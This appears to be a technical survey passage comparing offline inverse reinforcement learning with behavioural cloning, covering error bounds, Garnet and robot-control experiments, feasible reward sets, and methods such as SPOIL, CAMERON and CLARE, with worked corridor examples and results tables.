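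## When estimating a reward beats copying the expert

A learner that only has to reproduce the expert's behaviour can train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, but if it estimates a reward first, it must then turn that reward into a policy. *Learning from Demonstrations*, by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, examines when this extra work is worthwhile. It compares a large-margin classifier with SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, first through error bounds and then on random decision problems.

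### What a classifier's mistakes can cost

Suppose the training states come from a distribution ν, and the classifier's action differs from the expert's with probability ε. Let VE be the value of the expert's policy and V̂ the value of the classifier's. Piot and colleagues prove that for any reward R, averaged over ν,

E[VE(s) − V̂(s)] ≤ 2C‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)²

where ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward and C is a concentration coefficient. The expert does not have to be optimal.

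The proof follows the expert's trajectory and compares the two policies' actions at each step, assuming that the classifier's policy takes over afterwards:

E[VE(s) − V̂(s)] = Σₜ γᵗ E[ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) − V̂(sₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the expert's states and actions, and Q̂ is the action-value function of the classifier's policy. Each term is zero where the two policies agree and at most 2‖R‖/(1 − γ) where they disagree, because action values have magnitude at most ‖R‖/(1 − γ). The discounted number of disagreements is at most Cε/(1 − γ), and multiplying these two limits gives the bound.

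The coefficient C measures how much more often the expert later visits some states than those states appear in the training data. It equals 1 if the training states follow the expert's stationary distribution. In the three-cell corridor, with a third of the training states in each cell and γ = 0.9, C is 2.71, because the expert soon ends up in cell 3. For a classifier that is wrong in one of the three cells, the bound is 181. With a true reward of 1 in cell 3, the actual loss is 2.7 if the mistake is in cell 1, 5.7 if in cell 2 and 4.3 if in cell 3.

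With a discount factor of 0.99, C = 1 and ‖R‖ = 1, a classification error of 1% gives a bound of 200. Values lie between −100 and 100, so no two policies can differ by more than this. The bound is therefore informative only if the classifier makes fewer than one mistake per hundred steps. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, for tasks of fixed length, is looser, giving 2,000 at the same error rate for a task of 100 steps.

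### Two bounds under different rewards

The SCIRL bound has the same form, plus a term for errors in the feature expectations. Its concentration coefficient can also exceed 1 when the training states follow the expert's stationary distribution. Piot and colleagues conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the bounds limit different quantities. The classification bound limits how much worse the learner does than the expert under the expert's true reward, while the SCIRL bound limits only the expert's shortfall under the learned reward. The bounds also depend on the errors of different classifiers. SCIRL's inputs contain information about where actions lead, so it may make fewer mistakes on the same data. And since both bounds are upper limits, the method with the larger bound may still have the smaller loss.

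### Garnets with three kinds of reward

The experiments used 100 Garnets, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action led to one of 2 to 5 next states, with random probabilities, and the discount factor was 0.99. The learner received one trajectory of 50 to 500 steps from an optimal expert, starting in a random state. Relative entropy IRL also received 50 random trajectories of 10 steps. Piot and colleagues generated 100 datasets for each Garnet and trajectory length, so each average covers 10,000 runs. The score was the share of the expert's value that the learner lost under the true reward, averaged equally over all states.

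They repeated the experiment with three kinds of true reward:

- A dense reward had a separate value for every state–action pair, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- A sparse reward was zero for at least 98% of the pairs and between 0 and 1 for the rest.
- A state-only reward had one normally distributed value per state, whatever the action.

The results appear only as plots, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The last column of the table refers ahead to a second set of experiments, in which the dynamics changed after the demonstrations.

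| True reward | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Classifier ahead of both IRL methods as the data grow | Classifier ahead, and even the expert's old policy loses little |
| Sparse | IRL better than with dense rewards, classifier slightly worse | With enough data, IRL ahead of the expert's old policy |
| State-only | IRL ahead of the classifier | IRL ahead of the expert's old policy with less data |

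Piot and colleagues attribute the pattern to how informative the reward is about the right action. The less informative it is, the more an agent has to plan ahead. With a dense reward, an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward averages about 1.2 per step if there are five actions and 1.5 if there are ten. A mistake loses little reward after the current step, because similar rewards are available in whichever state follows. A state-only reward is the same for every action in a state, so the best action depends entirely on the next states. The classifier has no information about those states, but a planner with a roughly correct reward can compare them.

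Dense rewards are also hard to estimate, because they consist of 250 to 1,000 unrelated numbers and the expert's trajectory has at most 500 steps. The paper describes the representation only as tabular. If that means one feature per state, the IRL methods could not have represented a dense reward. Piot and colleagues present their account as an interpretation and note that no theorem yet explains why IRL does better with some rewards than with others.

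### What the planner contributed

Piot and colleagues used policy iteration with the true transition probabilities to turn the learned rewards into policies. They did this so that planning errors would not affect the comparison, but it gave the IRL methods information that the classifier did not have.

This information matters most in states missing from the demonstration. With a table of scores and a deterministic expert, the classifier should copy the expert perfectly in every recorded state and can only guess in the others. If each action has two possible next states, the expert's policy never leads into about one state in eight. A single trajectory, however long, can include such a state only as its starting point, yet these states count as much as any other in the test score. From such a state, the planner could find a route back to states where the learned reward was high. IRL's advantage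 in these tests therefore comes from the learned reward and the known dynamics together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The dynamics probably helped a lot, since the same two IRL methods did poorly in the later RCAL experiments, where they had to learn their policies from recordings.

Unequal trajectory lengths may also have hurt the performance of relative entropy IRL, as in the mountain car tests. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted visits add up to 9.6 in a 10-step trajectory and 39.5 in a 50-step one. No reweighting of the random trajectories could have matched the expert's counts unless the experimenters cut the expert's trajectory into shorter pieces.

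### When the dynamics change

For the second set of experiments, Piot and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each Garnet. Every action kept its possible next states but had new probabilities for reaching them. The demonstrations came from the original Garnet. The IRL methods used their learned rewards to optimise a new policy for each altered version, while the classifier's policy stayed the same. Piot and colleagues also ran the expert's original policy in the altered versions to show what a perfect copy would achieve.

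With dense rewards, the original policy remained nearly optimal, so a learned reward could improve little. The original policy lost much more value with sparse and state-only rewards, and the IRL methods did better than it did. This is the study's strongest result for IRL, because more demonstrations from the original environment would not help a copying method outperform the original policy. The IRL policies were still far from optimal. The vertical axes of these two plots start at 0.2, so every method apparently lost at least a fifth of the value that an expert adapted to the new dynamics would obtain.

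The result again depends on the planner having the exact new probabilities. A learner restricted to recordings would need transitions from the new environment or some other description of the change. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes this use of a reward. The user encodes the hypothetical change and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the altered problem, without new demonstrations. For imitation in an unchanged environment, the paper recommends behavioural cloning, which needs less computation and data because it does not model the transitions.

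The alterations were also mild in one respect, since each action could still lead only to places it could have led before. In the corridor with swapped actions, a reward that explained the demonstrations perfectly led the agent the wrong way. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty. Copying the expert's policy can fail in a new environment, but rewards that explain the same behaviour can also lead to different policies there. Many IRL methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily, and the paper cites experiments in which the resulting policies failed to transfer.

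Lazzati and Metelli's alternative is to average the rewards in a bounded set of those consistent with the demonstrations. A policy's return under the average reward equals the average of its returns under the individual rewards, so planning once with the average reward gives the policy with the highest average return over the set. They derive a formula for the average reward and estimate it from expert demonstrations alone. The resulting policy is a compromise between the candidate rewards and can still perform poorly under the reward the expert was actually pursuing.

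### When the reward is simpler than the policy

In an unchanged environment, a reward can still help if it is easier to describe than the policy. Osa and colleagues recommended choosing between cloning and IRL based on whether the policy or the reward gives the simpler description. For a four-legged robot, a reward for good footholds carries over to new terrain. But for manipulation tasks, a learner can often model the demonstrated movements without recovering a reward.

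*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for softmax experts, maximum-likelihood cloning and entropy-regularised IRL have the same solutions given unlimited data, provided cloning searches exactly the policies that are optimal for some reward in a given class. With finite data, the solutions still match if the transitions are also deterministic. Any statistical advantage of IRL must therefore come from restricting the rewards in a way the cloning learner does not, or from knowledge of random transitions.

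*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) estimates how strong such a restriction must be. It studies adversarial imitation with online interaction, so its results are only a guide to the offline case. To come within η of a deterministic expert's return, cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π|/η, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The adversarial method needs a number proportional to log N/η², where N is the effective number of candidate rewards. Ignoring constants, at η = 0.1 the adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations only if log N is less than a tenth of log|Π|. With a single candidate reward it needs none, because the task is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

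Newer theory is also more favourable to cloning than the 2013 bound. That bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because mistakes accumulate over a trajectory and once because each mistake can reduce all later rewards. The first factor is unnecessary if a learner can limit the share p of trajectories in which it departs from the expert at all, because its loss is then at most p times the largest possible difference between two returns. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra measured cloning's error over whole trajectories. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they showed that with maximum likelihood training, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, provided the policy class contains the expert's policy and is not too large.

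### Recent offline comparisons with cloning

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, tested what happens when that class is large. Their offline algorithm, SPOIL, learns action values and no explicit reward. It starts from the same sum of action-value gaps as the proof of the classification bound. Instead of assuming the worst for each disagreement, SPOIL alternates between two steps:

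1. Among the action-value functions that the user considers possible, find the one under which the expert's recorded actions most outscore the current policy's.
2. Shift the policy towards actions with higher values under that function.

The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the complexity of these value functions, not on that of the expert's policy.

The main test was a random problem with 500 states and 1,000 actions, in which seven features are enough to express the action values of any policy. One expert had a policy with seven parameters, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both, but cloning did much worse with the second. Since the two experts were meant to behave alike, the result mainly shows that cloning does worse when it has to search a large policy class. Moulin and colleagues say that the opposite case, a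 simple policy in a complicated environment, is not unusual, and they expect cloning to outperform SPOIL there.

SPOIL did better than cloning and about as well as IQ-Learn on CartPole, Acrobot and a simulated lunar lander. These scores are for the best policy each algorithm found, and identifying that policy normally requires running the candidates in the environment.

The SR-Reward experiments test an explicit reward with fewer outside aids than the Garnet study. Azad and colleagues trained the reward and the policy on the expert data that the cloning learner also received, with no known dynamics and no sampled set. Besides SparseQL, they used a second offline algorithm, f-DVL, with these results:

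| Tasks | Behavioural cloning | f-DVL with SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight D4RL tasks, average | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Picking up a cube | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| Stacking cubes | 51.4 | 70.7 |
| Turning a tap | 20.3 | 35.4 |

As with SparseQL, cloning did clearly worse only on the two tasks that require more precision. Azad and colleagues attribute the difference to cloning ignoring what happens after each action. The offline algorithm may also explain part of the difference. Separating its effect from the reward's would require running it with an uninformative reward, such as a constant. Selecting the best policy by test runs could also favour whichever method fluctuates more during training.

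Azad and colleagues also trained on smaller and lower-quality datasets. Scores fell by similar amounts for cloning, SR-Reward and the true reward, so these tests provide no evidence that a learned reward makes up for scarce or poor demonstrations.

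## What fixed data cannot determine, and what happens when the reward is optimised

Rewards that explain the same recordings equally well can assign different values to states and actions missing from those recordings. These differences do little harm until an algorithm optimises the chosen reward. Optimisation then steers the agent towards whatever scores highest, including states and actions that the reward overvalues.

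### Rewards compatible with missing data

Lazzati and colleagues study the whole set of rewards compatible with a deterministic expert, rather than picking one. Earlier work on such sets required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, which fixed data cannot establish for states the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the policy achieve the highest possible return from the starting states.

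Even this set cannot be learned exactly when the data lack some transitions. For example, whether going right is optimal depends on where going left leads, which cannot be learned from trajectories that never go left. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bracket the set between two others, and prove that no tighter bracket can be learned from the same data. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition function that agrees with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one.

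Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 of the three-cell corridor and makes three moves, without discounting. A reward is "certain" if it belongs to the sub-feasible set, "possible" if it belongs only to the super-feasible set, and "ruled out" otherwise.

| Reward | Expert data only | Random agent's data added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for right, −1 for left | Certain | Certain |
| 1 for each move made in cell 3 | Possible | Certain |
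| The same, plus 0.2 for going left in cell 1 | Possible | Certain |
| 1 for going left in cell 1, 0 otherwise | Ruled out | Ruled out |

With expert data alone, the true reward in the second row is possible but not certain, because going left from cell 1 might lead straight to cell 3. The third row illustrates what Lazzati and colleagues call a bitter lesson. If the learner has only a deterministic expert's data, no certain reward can give another action more immediate reward than the expert's action in the same state. The untried action might lead to the same next state as the expert's, and the higher immediate reward would then make it the better choice. This restriction brings IRL close to copying the expert. Data showing that the other action leads to a different next state remove the restriction.

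The all-zero reward belongs to both sets, so a "certain" reward can be uninformative. Lazzati and colleagues guarantee compatibility with the expert, but someone still has to choose a useful reward from the set.

### Coverage and pessimism

The guarantee requires that, in every state the expert visits, the policy that generated the sampled data has a positive probability of taking the expert's action at the same time step. If other actions are missing from the data, the gap between the two sets widens, but both sets remain valid.

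The expert set has to include every state the expert visits. If the expert reaches some state in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Once the set covers all the states the expert visits, further demonstrations add nothing about a deterministic expert's policy. Accuracy then depends on the sampled set, and halving the error requires a sampled set about four times as large.

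Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms. IRLO treats the observed frequencies of next states as exact probabilities, so it can call a reward certain by mistake. PIRLO adds pessimism. It builds a set 𝒞 of transition functions close to the observed frequencies, and calls a reward certain only if, in every state the expert visits and for every other action a,

min over p in 𝒞 of Q(s, aE; p) ≥ max over p in 𝒞 of Q(s, a; p)

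where aE is the expert's action. It rules a reward out only if the expert's best case is worse than some alternative's worst case.

Suppose that under a candidate reward the expert's action is worth exactly 1. Another action leads with probability 0.4 to a state worth 3 and otherwise to a state worth 0. This second action is worth 1.2, so the reward is incompatible with the expert. If three of ten samples reach the state worth 3, IRLO estimates the second action's value as 0.9 and wrongly accepts the reward. If 𝒞 allows probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5, that value could be anything from 0.3 to 1.5, so PIRLO leaves the reward undecided.

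With high probability, PIRLO's inner set contains only compatible rewards and its outer set contains all of them. Lazzati and colleagues propose using PIRLO to check rewards that other IRL methods produce, and tried it on highway driving data. This guarantee requires a larger sampled set. Their bound has an extra term that grows with the sixth power of the number of time steps, so doubling the length of the task multiplies that term by 64.

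Linear programming offers another way to describe compatible rewards. A reward r makes the expert optimal if there are state values v that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every pair, with equality for the expert's actions

The optimality conditions are linear in both r and v, so a standard solver can search for a reward that also meets other linear requirements. Kim and colleagues based an offline method on conditions of this kind in 2024. Their formulation also accepts human judgements that one trajectory is better than another, and each judgement adds one linear constraint on the reward.

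### Fixing the reward with an anchor action

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* recovers a single reward by assuming that the expert follows a softmax policy and that the user already knows the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Van der Laan and colleagues' reference distribution plays a similar role, but their method sets the average reward to zero.

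The expert's action probabilities determine the differences between action values within a state. The Bellman equation for the anchor action then determines their level. The method combines the two requirements in one objective, averaged over the expert's state–action pairs:

E[ −log πQ(a | s) + 1{a is the anchor} · (r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s, a))² ]

where πQ is the softmax policy for Q and V is the soft maximum of Q. After minimising it, the learner computes the other rewards with the inverse Bellman equation.

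A softmax expert occasionally tries every action, so in principle the expert set is enough without a sampled set. Lazzati and colleagues' negative result does not apply here because it assumes a deterministic expert. But the expert chooses an action worth 5 less than the best one only 0.7% as often, so data on serious mistakes accumulate slowly.

More data cannot correct a wrong anchor. Suppose a softmax expert in the corridor has a true reward of 1 in cell 3 for either action. If the user correctly supplies the rewards for going left (0, 0 and 1), the method recovers the true reward. If the user instead assumes that going left is worth 0 everywhere, the method recovers rewards of 0, 0.9 and 0.9 for going right, which explain the expert's behaviour just as well. But if the corridor is then rewired so that the two actions swap effects, an agent that starts in cell 1 and maximises this reward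 moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and never reaches the goal.

Random transitions cause a problem here, as they do for RCAL, because each recording shows only one next state. Squaring the error for each transition adds γ² times the variance of V(s′), and more data do not remove this excess. In the slippery corridor, the excess is 0.67 for going right from cell 2, even if all the values are correct. The method therefore trains a second function to predict V(s′) from the state and action, and subtracts γ² times its squared prediction error.

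The paper objects to computing a reward from the action values of occupancy-matching methods such as IQ-Learn, because those values may not satisfy the Bellman equation. However, under the one-to-one map described earlier, any Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward that the inverse equation assigns to it. IQ-Learn's Q may still fail to satisfy the equation for the expert's actual reward, or for a known anchor reward. The objection is therefore serious only if the goal is to recover the true reward, rather than any reward that explains the behaviour.

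The main experiment concerns a manager who decides each period whether to maintain a bus engine, at a cost equal to its mileage, or replace it for 5. The method's algorithm, GLADIUS, learned the reward with a neural network. A comparison method, ML-IRL, received the true transition probabilities and the fact that costs are linear. After 1,000 simulated bus histories, their estimates of the maintenance reward were:

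| Mileage | Observations | True reward | GLADIUS | ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.01 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −4.97 | −5.07 |
| 7 | 8 | −7 | −6.77 | −7.09 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.36 | −10.13 |

GLADIUS had the lower average error, 0.52% against 0.64%, because the score weights each mileage by how often the expert encountered it. At mileages with little or no data, correctly assuming linearity worked better than using the flexible network. IQ-Learn's average error was 113%, but its objective cannot include an anchor reward, so part of that error may come from choosing a different but equivalent reward.

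### The smallest reward that explains the behaviour

Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a selection rule that needs no known rewards. They first estimate the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which amounts to behavioural cloning. The rewards that explain this policy take the form λ log π(a | s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)], where λ measures how random the expert is and f(s) is again a free constant for each state. They choose the f that minimises the average squared reward, and this f is unique under mild conditions.

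Their main theorem bounds the squared error of the estimated reward. If the policy class contains the expert's policy and there is no penalty, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

λ² κ τ D / N

Here N is the number of recorded steps, and D measures the complexity of the policy class. The mixing time τ measures how long the recorded process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight in the average. Doubling N halves the bound. The theorem also requires every action to have at least some minimum probability in every state, and the algorithm uses the true transition function. In a strictly offline setting, the learner would have to estimate that function, which would add an error the theorem does not cover.

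The error is also measured against the smallest reward, which may differ from the expert's. For the softmax expert in the corridor, with λ = 1 and equal weights, the smallest reward is −0.28, 0.20 and 0.63 for going right in cells 1, 2 and 3, and −0.31, −0.35 and 0.11 for going left. Unlimited data would bring the estimate closer to these values, not to the true reward. After the actions swap, the smallest reward leads to the same behaviour as RCAL's one-reward solution, which earns about half of the best possible return.

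### How optimisation finds the errors

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, use the term reward extrapolation error for a learned reward that is wrong outside the data and misguides the agent there. The damage builds up in stages:

1. The reward model fits the recorded pairs, and its values elsewhere depend on how it generalises. Some are too high and some too low.
2. The policy optimiser looks for the highest values, so it favours pairs with positive errors. If a hundred untried actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 2.5.
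3. The policy returns to an overrated pair as often as it can. Suppose the learned reward in the corridor is correct except for going left in cell 1, where the wall keeps the agent in place. An error of 0.82 there, collected at every step with γ = 0.9, is worth 8.2. Walking to cell 3 is worth only 8.1.

The algorithm that trains the policy adds errors of its own. It usually relies on the best estimated value at the next state, and the action that looks best there may be one that nobody tried. Suppose the reward is correct but the value estimate for going left in cell 3 is always 0.5 above the one for going right. The estimate x for going right then settles where

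x = 1 + 0.9 (x + 0.5)

which gives 14.5, although the true value is 10. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an online learner corrects such errors by trying the overrated action, whereas in fixed data they accumulate. LSPI's failure on the expert-only highway data shows how poor value estimates can spoil a policy even when the reward is probably adequate.

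If the reward is too high by e at every step and the best next value is too high by b, the total error is (e + γb) / (1 − γ), or 10e + 9b for γ = 0.9. An agent that is offline only in the weaker sense can correct b by interacting with the environment and observing where its actions lead, but it cannot correct e, because its reward is fixed and the environment provides no evidence that the reward is wrong.

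### A discriminator trained once

A simple way to lower the reward for unfamiliar behaviour is to train a classifier, or discriminator, to distinguish the expert set from other recordings, and to use its output as a fixed reward. If both datasets have equal weight, the ideal output is

D(s, a) = pE(s, a) / [pE(s, a) + pU(s, a)]

where pE and pU are the frequencies of the pair in the expert set and in the other, unlabelled set. The reward is close to 1 for pairs that occur mainly in the expert set and close to 0 for pairs that occur mainly in the other.

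Good behaviour in the unlabelled set distorts this reward. The table uses two-move trajectories from cell 1 in the corridor to compare an unlabelled set that comes entirely from the random agent with one where half the trajectories come from a second expert.

| Pair | Unlabelled set all random | Half from an expert | Half from an expert, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, right | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
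| Cell 2, right | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Cell 1 or 2, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the frequency of each state-action pair is known exactly, good behaviour in the unlabelled set shrinks the differences between rewards but does not change their order. When states are continuous, hardly any pair occurs twice, so a flexible network can learn to recognise individual recordings. It may then give expert behaviour a reward near 0 merely because that behaviour comes from the unlabelled set.

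Zolna and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL). As Jarboui and Perchet explain, ORIL allows for expert-like transitions in the unlabelled set by using a positive-unlabelled loss. The standard form of such a loss is

η EE[−log D] + EU[−log(1 − D)] − η EE[−log(1 − D)]

where EE and EU are averages over the expert and unlabelled sets, and η is the share of the unlabelled set that resembles the expert. The last term removes the penalty that the middle term imposes on this share. With η = 0.5, the loss gives the corrected column in the table.

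The recordings do not determine η. In this example, they are consistent with any value up to 0.625, because the random agent also goes right some of the time. Above 0.625, the penalty on a high output for going right in cell 2 becomes negative, and the loss can fall without limit. Even with a larger dataset, someone would have to supply η from knowledge of how the unlabelled data was produced.

### Updating the reward as the policy changes

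A discriminator trained once compares the expert with whoever produced the other recordings. Jarboui and Perchet argue that this does not solve the IRL problem, in which the reward has to distinguish the expert from the learner's current policy. Online, the learner would run that policy to see what it does. Their algorithm, CAMERON, estimates this from recordings. It works with costs, so low values are good:

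1. Learn a transition model from all the recordings.
2. Train a policy for the current cost with COMBO, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. COMBO raises the estimated long-run cost of pairs that the policy reaches in the model and lowers it for recorded pairs.
3. Estimate which pairs the new policy would visit.
4. Train a discriminator to distinguish those pairs from the expert's, and use its output as the new cost. Then repeat from step 2.

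Step 3 uses a second classifier to separate the policy's future visits from the recorded pairs. If its output for a pair is C, the policy visits that pair C/(1 − C) times as often as it occurs in the recordings, so an output of 0.8 means four times as often. A generator network learns to produce pairs with these frequencies. The estimate still depends on coverage, because no ratio can recover a pair that never occurs in the recordings.

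CAMERON combines the generator's pairs in equal parts with exploratory recordings and with pairs from the transition model. Jarboui and Perchet limit the model to ten steps at a time because its errors accumulate. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, steps after the tenth carry 35% of the total weight, so these short runs cannot replace the generator.

Jarboui and Perchet tested CAMERON on three simulated robots, using expert data together with data from random and partly trained policies. It achieved lower costs than ORIL and another method with a fixed learned reward, and was competitive with COMBO trained on the true cost. In a test on the half-cheetah, removing any of the three sources of pairs made performance worse. The results are reported only as box plots and, as in the SPOIL tests, the scores are for the best policy from each training run.

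### CLARE: weighting the data by model error

Yue and colleagues also learn a transition model and alternate between updating the reward and the policy. Their method, CLARE, tries to keep the policy in regions where the model is accurate. It updates the reward r by minimising

Z Eπ[r] − EE[r] − ED[β r] + Z ψ(r)

The first term averages rewards over pairs that the current policy reaches in the model, and the update lowers those rewards. The next two terms raise rewards on the expert set and, with a weight β(s, a) for each pair, on all the recordings. The function ψ penalises large rewards, and Z = 1 + ED[β] makes the total weight on lowered rewards equal to the total weight on raised ones. With β = 0 everywhere, this is maximum entropy IRL in a learned model.

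The weights come from a bound on how far the policy's return J(π) can fall below the expert's:

J(πE) − J(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · (average model error) + 2 TV(π̂, Ê) + 2 TV(Ê, E)

The model error is the total variation distance between the true and estimated next-state distributions, averaged over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model. TV(π̂, Ê) is the distance between those visits and the recorded expert's, and TV(Ê, E) is the distance between the recordings and the expert's true behaviour. Only more demonstrations can reduce TV(Ê, E). The model error term is very sensitive to the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, an average model error of 1% contributes 1.98 to the bound, while the difference being bounded cannot exceed 2 on the same scale if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

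Under this bound, shifting a small share δ of visits away from an expert pair adds at most 2δ to the distance from the expert, but reduces the model-error term if the visits go to a pair where the model is more accurate. Yue and colleagues show that the shift improves the bound when the scaled model errors of the two pairs differ by more than 2. Their target behaviour therefore copies the expert except where the model is especially poor, and moves those visits to the pairs where the model is most accurate. The formula does not guarantee that any policy can produce this target. In the corridor, it could remove the visits to cell 2 and keep those to cell 3, although the only way to cell 3 is through cell 2.

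In practice, CLARE estimates model error from the uncertainty of several neural networks and compares it with a threshold u. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 expert pairs and 3,000 of 5,000 other pairs exceed the threshold. CLARE cancels the weight of the 1,000 uncertain expert pairs, which is 20% of the expert set's total, and spreads it equally over the 6,000 reliable pairs. If no expert pair exceeds the threshold, there is nothing to spread, so all the weights are zero. Lower-quality data then no longer directly raise any rewards, though they still help to train the transition model.

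Yue and colleagues compared CLARE with IQ-Learn, cloning and a version of maximum entropy IRL that uses COMBO to train the policy. The table shows average returns for 10,000 recorded transitions, either all from an expert or split evenly between an expert and a random policy.

| Data | Robot | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Cloning | Maximum entropy with COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 2,874 | 257 | 18 | −525 |
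| Expert and random | Hopper | 1,892 | 524 | 110 | 1 |
| Expert and random | Ant | 1,960 | −247 | −428 | 114 |
| Expert and random | Half-cheetah | 1,114 | 124 | −87 | −11 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 4,991 | 2,445 | 1,666 | 23 |
| Expert only | Hopper | 2,605 | 2,854 | 1,436 | 35 |
| Expert only | Ant | 3,940 | 375 | 1,798 | 48 |
| Expert only | Half-cheetah | 4,975 | 3,751 | 242 | 0 |

CLARE led in every row except Hopper with expert data only. It matched the expert data on Walker2d but reached less than half the expert's 10,749 on the half-cheetah. Its lead over cloning on mixed data may be misleading. Cloning scored 1,666 on Walker2d with 10,000 expert transitions and 18 when half the data were random, which suggests that it also copied the random half. CLARE is given the information about which half came from the expert, and a user with that information would clone only that half.

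The comparison with maximum entropy IRL is more relevant to reward extrapolation, and the gap is very large. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because CLARE also has a term that keeps its policy close to recorded behaviour. In another test, lowering the threshold u, which makes the weighting more conservative, improved performance, and this is better evidence for the weights. Yue and colleagues say that the effect varies between tasks and that users have to tune u. Without access to the environment or the true reward, a user cannot directly tell which setting is best.

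### Experts who make mistakes

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithms take the expert's action in each state from a single recorded example. If the corridor expert goes right three times out of four, the algorithms will wrongly record left as its action in cell 1 a quarter of the time. They then return sets of rewards that make going left optimal. For this expert, using the most common action in each state would fix the problem, given enough recordings.

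The softmax model allows for mistakes, but it treats their frequency as evidence about value. The expert who goes right three times out of four in every cell may just be careless, regardless of how much reward is at stake. Suppose the true reward is 1 in cell 3, and the user supplies the correct anchor rewards for going left. With unlimited data, the empirical-risk method then returns 1.10, 0.20 and 1.20 for going right in the three cells, where the true rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The constant error rate leads the method to assign a high reward to going right in cell 1.

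Consistent mistakes leave even less evidence. A driver who takes a long route because they do not know about a shorter one produces the same recordings as a driver who prefers its scenery. Recording more trips would not separate the two explanations. Separating them requires other information, such as the driver's own comparison of the two routes or an assumption about what the driver knows.

### Where different data would help

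A larger sampled set reduces errors in the transition model only for the actions it contains, so a thousand varied transitions can improve the model more than a million repetitions of the same route. Neither kind of data can determine the free constants in a softmax expert's reward.

Recordings of the same expert in a changed environment can resolve ambiguity about the reward that recordings from one environment leave. In the corridor, suppose one set of recordings comes from the original controls and another from the swapped ones, with the same softmax expert, reward and discount factor. The rewards that fit the first set differ by f(s) − γE[f(s′)], and those that fit the second differ by an expression of the same form with different next states. Solving the resulting equations for all six state–action pairs shows that f must be constant to fit both sets, so the recordings together determine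 the reward up to an added constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general version of this result for sufficiently different environments.
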